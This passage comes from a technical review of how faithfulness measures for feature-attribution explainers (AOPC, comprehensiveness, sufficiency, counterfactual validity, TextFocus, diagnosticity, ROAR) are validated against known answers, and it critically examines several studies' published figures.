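Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explainers on film and business reviews, news articles and SNLI. On short business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

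They then checked how closely the rankings before and after normalising agreed, using Kendall's rank correlation. These are the results for the longer texts:

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness / sufficiency | Ranking of explainers, comprehensiveness / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews | 0.87 / 0.47 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
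| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| AG-News articles | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.83 |

Normalising often reorders the models but mostly preserves the order of the explainers. For a single text and model, it can't change the order of the explainers, because every score goes through the same formula. The small changes come from averaging over many texts, because texts with a narrow range between the limits count for more after normalising. The figures for SNLI and AG-News involve only three models each, so a single swap changes them a lot.

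Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare raw AOPC scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. The exhaustive search in that study's supplement shows how the limits can affect such a comparison. On SST-2, LIME reached 93% of the best possible comprehensiveness score with both standard and counterfactual training. The best possible score was 56.29 with standard training and 49.26 with counterfactual training. LIME's raw score fell from 52.42 to 45.75, which would suggest a loss of faithfulness if the raw scores were compared alone.

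Normalised scores still don't isolate the quality of the explanation. The "or" and "and" models in the earlier table have the same Shapley values, 0.35 each for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 each for x₃ and x₄. Removing the features in that order gives the "or" model the highest possible AOPC, 0.60, and so a normalised comprehensiveness of 1. The same order gives the "and" model an AOPC of 0.85, which normalises to 0.73. The best order for the "and" model breaks both pairs first, by removing x₁ and then x₃, which a ranking by individual influence doesn't capture.

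This affects how to interpret differences that remain after normalising. The explainer DecompX follows each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer. On the longer business reviews, its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions built into explainers, such as independence between features. That seems plausible, but the "and" model shows that such a gap can arise even with a principled attribution.

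Normalising doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words in its input with the end-of-text token. The model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on SNLI were then similar, suggesting that the order of removal hardly mattered. They suspect that an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence quickly disrupts the model, whichever word it replaces.

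#### What it costs

With a beam size of 5 and a BERT model, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on an A100 GPU, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. Researchers can store the limits and reuse them for every explainer they test on the same model and texts.

News articles required much more computation because the limits stabilised only at a beam size of 1,000. At a typical length of 37 words, this takes about 1.4 million model calls, roughly as many as a 512-token text takes with a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues speculate that features in these articles must be removed together before the output changes, as the two adjectives must in the three-word review. Text length alone is therefore not enough to predict the number of model calls needed.

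Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever a study compares models, even if the models differ only in their random seed. A study that only ranks explainers on one model can usually skip normalisation.

### Which measure can be applied where

The data, the access to the model and the search each rule out some measures. In the table, N is the number of features, and the model calls are per input:

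| Measure | Categorical columns | Continuous columns | Text | Model access | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, one set size | Yes, with valid categories as replacements | Yes, with a median or sampled values | Yes | Probabilities | None, three calls if each removal uses one replacement |
| Decision flip ratio | Yes, as above | Yes, as above | Yes | Labels | None, two calls if each removal uses one replacement |
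| Deletion curve or AOPC | Yes, as above | Yes, as above | Yes | Probabilities | None, about N calls |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Yes, as above | Yes, as above | Yes | Probabilities | None, about N calls |
| Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity | Yes, as above | Yes, as above | Yes | Probabilities | None, a random sample of subsets |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | Only if the model embeds them, and untested | No | Yes | Probabilities and embeddings | None, a few random maskings |
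| Validity by exhaustive search | Yes, for a few columns | Only with rounding or a tree model | One token, rarely two | Labels, or probabilities for soft validity | Every combination of values |
| C and C_soft by gradient search | Only if the model embeds them | Yes, for smooth models | Yes, but the result may match no real word | Gradients and embeddings | Optimisation for each input |
| Normalised AOPC | Yes, with valid categories as replacements | Yes, with a median or sampled values | Yes, up to a few hundred tokens | Probabilities | Orderings, once for each limit |

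## Checking the measures against known answers

A measure of faithfulness can be wrong too. The most direct way to find out is to try it on a model simple enough for researchers to know the correct attributions:

1. Work out from the model's parameters which features it relied on for each prediction.
2. Run several explainers on the same predictions and count how often each one finds those features. This gives the correct ranking of the explainers.
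3. Score the same explanations with the measure, which has no access to the correct answers, and rank the explainers by their scores.
4. Compare the two rankings.

Kendall's tau (τ) makes the comparison one pair of explainers at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same explainer ahead, and discordant if they disagree. For n explainers without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

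Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Six explainers form 15 pairs, so each additional mistake lowers τ by 2/15, or 0.133.

### Six explainers and a logistic regression

Ge and colleagues used this test to compare their counterfactual scores with removal measures. Their Adults dataset covers 15,682 people, half of whom earn more than $50,000 a year. Ge and colleagues treated its twelve features as categorical. Movie Reviews contains about 10,400 short reviews, split almost equally between positive and negative. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of each dataset and explained its predictions for a held-out 10%, about 1,568 people and 1,044 reviews. The models correctly classified 77.57% of the people and 71.20% of the reviews.

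The six explainers were LIME, Anchors, omission, random choice, Decision Boundary and the logistic regression itself. Decision Boundary samples altered copies of the input and picks the copy that changes the label with the fewest edits. The logistic regression explainer reports the most important feature according to the model's own weights. In the main test, every explanation was a single feature.

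These are the results for Adults, in the correct order. Validity comes from the exhaustive search through real categories, and C_soft from the gradient search through embeddings.

| Explainer | Correct features found | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Decision flip ratio (higher is better) | Validity (higher is better) | C_soft (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
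| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.1661 | 0.1096 | 0.3807 | 0.3565 | 0.0667 |
| LIME | 0.6466 | 0.1228 | 0.1536 | 0.2378 | 0.2844 | 0.0462 |
| Decision Boundary | 0.3173 | 0.1396 | 0.1466 | 0.3812 | 0.2736 | 0.0453 |
| Anchors | 0.2334 | 0.1372 | 0.1483 | 0.3163 | 0.2073 | 0.0281 |
| Omission | 0.1033 | 0.0314 | 0.2546 | 0.0436 | 0.0689 | 0.0092 |
| Random | 0.0746 | 0.0217 | 0.2744 | 0.0587 | 0.0682 | 0.0069 |

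Comprehensiveness ranks the logistic regression first, then Decision Boundary, Anchors, LIME, omission and random choice. It wrongly puts Decision Boundary and Anchors ahead of LIME but orders the other 13 pairs correctly, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. Validity and C both order all 15 pairs correctly, so τ = 1.0 for each.

On Movie Reviews, all the counterfactual scores come from the gradient search:

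| Explainer | Correct features found | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Decision flip ratio | Validity | Proximity (lower is better) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.2272 | 0.4121 | 0.2898 | 0.95 | 0.0775 | 12.2585 |
| Anchors | 0.5390 | 0.1956 | 0.4140 | 0.2566 | 0.9197 | 0.1088 | 8.4492 |
| LIME | 0.3065 | 0.0868 | 0.4233 | 0.1365 | 0.9102 | 0.1194 | 7.6240 |
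| Decision Boundary | 0.0946 | 0.0391 | 0.4337 | 0.0765 | 0.8944 | 0.1376 | 6.5007 |
| Random | 0.0790 | 0.0376 | 0.4325 | 0.0838 | 0.8743 | 0.1573 | 5.5590 |
| Omission | 0.0492 | 0.0483 | 0.4377 | 0.0972 | 0.8920 | 0.1405 | 6.3479 |

The published validity of 0.1099 for the logistic regression must be a misprint. Multiplying its C by its proximity gives 0.95, the value in the table.

Ge and colleagues report these values of τ:

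| Measure | Adults | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, zero embedding | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Sufficiency, zero embedding | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Comprehensiveness, "unknown" embedding | not run | 0.733 |
| Sufficiency, "unknown" embedding | not run | 0.600 |
| Decision flip ratio | 0.467 | 0.600 |
| C, exhaustive search | 1.000 | not run |
| C, gradient search | not run | 0.867 |
| C_soft, gradient search | 1.000 | 0.867 |

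The paper's own table shows 0 for the cases marked "not run", which a reader could mistake for a correlation of zero. The researchers did not mask categorical features or search exhaustively through words.

### How secure the win is

The counterfactual scores do better on both datasets, but only by very few pairs. On Movie Reviews, C is wrong on one of the fifteen pairs and comprehensiveness is wrong on two.

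That pair involves omission, whose results look wrong. Omission uses the same calculation as comprehensiveness does when one feature is removed, so no explainer could beat it on that measure if both used the same replacement rule. Yet it came fifth on Adults and fourth on Movie Reviews. Either omission removed features differently from comprehensiveness, or the code contained an error. Without omission, comprehensiveness and C both rank the other five explainers perfectly on Movie Reviews, so neither measure leads.

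Validity still leads comprehensiveness on Adults when omission is excluded, with a τ of 1.0 against 0.6. But the perfect score depends partly on small differences. Omission's validity of 0.0689 corresponds to 108 of the 1,568 people and random choice's 0.0682 to 107, so the order of those two depends on one person. Validity also puts LIME ahead of Decision Boundary by only about 17 people, which could easily be chance. LIME's lead over Anchors, about 120 people, is more convincing.

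Some of the pairs are also too easy to be a useful test. The logistic regression defines the correct features and is also one of the methods being ranked, so it finds all of them by definition, and any reasonable measure should rank random choice near the bottom. Among LIME, Decision Boundary and Anchors on Adults, comprehensiveness orders one of the three pairs correctly and validity orders all three correctly. The evidence for the counterfactual scores on tables therefore comes mostly from where they rank LIME, for one model.

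On text, validity contributes little to the differences between explainers. The gradient search could flip the label by changing nearly any word, so even random explanations had a validity of 0.87, compared with 0.07 on Adults. The best explainer reached 0.95. Most of the difference between explainers came from proximity, which in this model depends on a word's position rather than on what the word contributed. The distance for the logistic regression's words was half that for random words.

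#### Figures that do not add up

Several published figures for Movie Reviews are inconsistent:

- The C_soft scores equal 1 divided by proximity, although the formula divides soft validity by proximity. Random choice has a published score of 6.3586, but the formula gives 0.7769/0.1573 = 4.94. For the logistic regression, the figures are 12.91 and 10.99. The ranking is the same either way.
- The sufficiency scores are identical to four decimal places for the zero embedding and the "unknown" embedding, while the comprehensiveness scores differ. One row was probably copied from the other.
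- The sufficiency scores give a τ of 0.867, and the ranks printed beside them give 0.733. Neither matches the reported 0.6. If the scores are right, sufficiency did as well as C on text.

Ge and colleagues also claim an average improvement of 17.83% over comprehensiveness. They averaged the gains in Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation, over the two datasets, dividing each gain by the new score. Dividing by the baseline, as is usual, gives about 22%. They credit C with this improvement on both datasets, but the Adults figures in the average are for C_soft. Both percentages reflect a difference of only one or two pairs per dataset, so they are less precise than they sound.

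A smaller test on Adults used two features per explanation and four explainers. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the decision flip ratio each wrongly ranked Anchors above the logistic regression, for a τ of 0.667, while C_soft ranked all four correctly. Again the difference is one pair, and that pair includes the logistic regression, which is the answer key. C_soft barely separated Anchors from LIME, scoring them 0.0702 and 0.0699. The answer key is also puzzling, because two features picked at random from twelve should include a sixth of the correct ones on average, but the reported share is 0.2991.

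### Why a linear model is an easy case

A logistic regression adds up the contributions of its features, so it has no pairs like "delightful, charming" in which either word alone has the same effect as both. Setting a word's embedding to zero in this model removes only that word's contribution, whereas in BERT it can also disrupt how the network processes the remaining words. The experiment therefore can't test one of the main arguments for counterfactuals, which is that they avoid this disruption.

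On Adults, the removal measures also differed from the exhaustive search in the values they used: a zero embedding that matches no category, rather than real categories. Removal with randomly chosen real categories might have done just as well as the search. However, C_soft also reached a τ of 1.0, even though its gradient search could move embeddings to points that match no category.

Even a linear model can have more than one correct answer, because the most important feature could be the one with the largest weight or the one with the largest weight times value. Potyka and colleagues used the weights alone as their answer key, which favoured LIME over SHAP. Ge and colleagues cite a textbook by Molnar for how they identified the important features. With embeddings, the choice matters because the gradient search depends on the weights of a position, while removal with zeros depends on those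 weights multiplied by the word's embedding. A measure can match the answer key simply because both use the same definition of importance.

Testing more models would take little work. Pereira and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of 32 tables, and the same four steps would work on all 32 models under both definitions.

### Building the answer into the data

Researchers can also check attributions against a formula they chose themselves. To make a synthetic table like the one in the Capital One study by Hameed and colleagues, they generate records from the formula, then train a model on them. The formula's coefficients describe the data exactly, but they may not describe the model. For example, if income depends only on occupation, and clerical workers nearly always work 40 hours a week, a model may learn to use hours. An attribution that correctly gives weight to hours would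 then fail the test.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, call a model trained on such controlled data a grey box, because researchers have good reason to believe it relies on certain cues but don't fully understand it. A glass box is a model written by hand, so researchers fully understand its behaviour. Glass boxes give firmer answers, but they resemble the models people want to explain even less than grey boxes do.

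People can also read decision trees. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, derived perfectly faithful explanations from decision trees for images and checked whether existing measures gave them perfect scores. None did, and the best measure was 30% away from the expected value. They conclude that the measures are not reliable enough for real use.

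That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A measure that scores every explanation 30% too low would still rank explainers correctly. Expecting a perfect score may also be wrong, because a defensible attribution reached a normalised comprehensiveness of only 0.73 in the "and" model of Edin and colleagues.

#### Languages with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small neural networks to recognise artificial languages. In one language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same, whatever follows. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings, so they must have been comparing the first two symbols. The researchers then tested explainers that score pairs of symbols by how strongly they interact. They recorded how highly each explainer ranked the correct pair, on a scale from 0 (last) to 1 (first). Random scores would average about 0.5.

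The replacement rule greatly affected the score of group ablation, which replaces two symbols together and compares the outputs. Group ablation scored 0.49 with a zero vector and 1.00 with replacements from other correct strings. In a second language, made of nested round and square brackets, it scored 0.684 with zeros and 1.000 when each bracket changed to the other type.

The bracket language also exposes a weakness in comprehensiveness. A correct string stays correct when both brackets of a matching pair are changed, as from "( )" to "[ ]", but not when any other two brackets are. With this replacement rule, comprehensiveness should be close to 0 for a matching pair and high for any other two brackets, so a tester who looked for the pair with the highest comprehensiveness would pick a wrong pair every time. A logistic regression could never reveal this problem, because its features don't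 interact.

The results did not carry over to natural language. For a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, the answer key was each word's link to its grammatical parent. Group ablation scored 0.702 when it replaced words with zeros, but only 0.518 when it replaced them with random words sampled by frequency. Either results on the artificial languages don't predict results on English, or the model relied less on grammatical links than the answer key implied. Jumelet and Zuidema call the difficulty of extending such findings to large models the Attribution Generalisation problem. The same problem affects measures tested only on a logistic regression.

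### Mixing sentences with known labels

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) obtain an answer key for ordinary text classifiers by joining sentences from different classes into one text, called a mosaic. Half of the sentences belong to a target class, such as positive reviews. Words that count in favour of the class should be in those sentences, and words that count against it in the others.

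TextFocus is the share of the attribution that falls where it should. For each sentence, the method adds up the positive and the negative scores separately and divides both by the number of words, so that long sentences don't dominate. Take a mosaic of "The cast is delightful" and "The plot drags badly", with positive as the target class:

| Sentence | Word scores | Correctly placed, per word | Wrongly placed, per word |
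|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is delightful | "delightful" +0.40, "cast" −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The plot drags badly | "drags" −0.28, "plot" +0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The score is (0.10 + 0.07) / (0.10 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.89. The formulas in the article keep the minus signs of negative scores, which would raise this result to a perfect 1, so the measure only makes sense with absolute values.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six explainers on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained separately for three classification tasks. Only two did clearly better than chance:

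| Explainer | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient × activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The average TextFocus score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51 on a model with random parameters, as it should if TextFocus responds to what the model has learned. The order of the sentences made little difference.

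The answer key is coarse, however. Giving the score of "delightful" to "The" in the same sentence would leave TextFocus at 0.89, so the measure doesn't show whether an explainer found the right word. TextFocus also depends on human labels, although Mariotti and colleagues use only sentences that the model classified correctly. Even then, a positive review can contain criticism, and correctly giving the critical words a negative score lowers an explainer's TextFocus score.

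The researchers used mosaics to compare explainers but did not use them to check comprehensiveness or sufficiency. That check would be easy to add because the mosaics already rank the explainers. However, four of the six explainers scored near 0.5, so the check could show little more than whether a measure ranks Integrated Gradients and LIME above the rest.

### Real explanations against random ones

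Diagnosticity can be estimated without known answers. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define it as the probability that a measure rates explanation u as more faithful than explanation v, given that u is more faithful. Since nobody knows which of two explanations is more faithful, they take u from a real explainer and v from random numbers. If the probability that u is more faithful exceeds 1 − ε for every pair, the estimate is off by less than ε, but nobody can measure ε.

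They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The table gives average diagnosticity in percent, and the average number of model calls for each text:

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
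| Share of words removed before a flip | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Flip after removing the top word | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1.0 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because both have high diagnosticity and need few model calls. The high diagnosticity is useful evidence that the two measures respond to something real. But two of the four explainers, LIME and omission, delete words, as the measures do, so part of the agreement may come from the shared method.

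The figures of 8.1% and 10.5% are far below the level of guessing mostly because diagnosticity counts ties as failures, such as when neither explanation flips the label. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, removing the top word flipped 25.5% of labels for LIME and 3.4% for random scores. If these flips were independent, LIME would score higher in 24.6% of the comparisons, lower in 2.5%, and tie in the rest. Diagnosticity would then be about 25%, even though LIME would score higher in 91% of the comparisons that aren't ties. The measure is of little use for a single text but could still rank explainers over a large dataset.

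Monotonicity does well here, unlike in Zhou and Shah's comparison. Chan and colleagues define it differently, correlating the output with the sizes of the attribution scores and not just with the order in which words are added back.

#### When real is no better than random

The results also depend on the explainers. For ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Zhao and Aletras found only about half the diagnosticity that Chan and colleagues did. Ties may explain part of the gap, because Zhao and Aletras count any rise in probability as a fall of zero. They also didn't use LIME or omission. Their five explainers were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the gradient multiplied by the input, and two based on attention weights.

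Soft comprehensiveness ranked DeepLIFT above random scores in 56.1% of comparisons, the highest figure for any of the five explainers, while ordinary comprehensiveness did so in 37.2%. Zhao and Aletras count the higher figure in favour of the soft measure. But TextFocus found DeepLIFT no better than chance on a similar model. If that is also true on Zhao and Aletras's models, a correct measure should rank DeepLIFT above random scores about half of the time, and exceeding that rate is no advantage.

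*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a study of tables, has a similar limitation. It applies SHAP and LIME to sets of different models that fit the same data about equally well, and compares the order of the attributions with the order of the models' sensitivity to each feature. On California house prices, the average rank correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, with eleven correlated chemical measurements, they were about 0.3 for both. Random attributions scored about 0, so the measure detects a signal. These results don't show whether the low scores on wine come from poor explanations or from a test that works poorly on correlated columns.

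*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a language model has learned instead of relying on random explanations, which gives researchers better grounds for saying which of two explanations fits the model. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful, even if the sales figure is correct. The method evaluates explanations written as sentences, and it depends on the edit changing the model's reasoning as intended. A similar edit could provide known answers for feature attributions.

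### Judging a measure by the expected winner

When there is no known answer, researchers sometimes judge a measure by whether it ranks explainers as theory predicts. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues do this for ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). ROAR often rates well-founded explainers below random choice, and they argue that this happens because of how the test treats negative scores.

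ROAR, which removes the highest-scored words and retrains the model, can give a poor score to an explanation that identified the words correctly. In a film-review classifier, for example, it removes "delightful" from a positive review but leaves "drags", which counted against the prediction. In negative reviews, it removes the criticism and leaves any praise. The retrained model can then learn that "drags" indicates a positive review, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation scores poorly.

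Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scored features instead, so that a good explanation leads to high accuracy after retraining. They also replace full retraining with brief further training of the original model. In the version that needs the least compute, they adjust only the final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which makes training about 100 times faster. This also keeps the tested model closer to the one that made the predictions.

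Their experiments use only images. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient. On three small datasets, every version that kept the highest-scored features produced this order, while ROAR rated all three explainers worse than random. They then ran the cheapest version on ImageNet photographs, together with a version that removes the pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative. The gap in accuracy between the two, averaged over different shares of removed pixels, should be large for a good explainer:

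| Explainer | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |

For the Swin transformer, the explainers don't rank in the expected order, and Cai and colleagues attribute this to Integrated Gradients. They may be right, since on the function (x₁ − x₂)², with both inputs moving from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 even though changing either one alone changes the output. But the expected order can't validate the measure when agreement counts in the measure's favour and disagreement counts against the explainer. The replacement value for removed pixels is the same as the baseline of Integrated Gradients, which gives that explainer an advantage over the other two.

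The problem with negative scores should also affect text and tables, since it arises whenever a feature can count against a class. A synthetic table with a hand-written model would test the proposed remedy better than the expected ranking of explainers does, because the correct attributions would not depend on which explainer the researchers trust.
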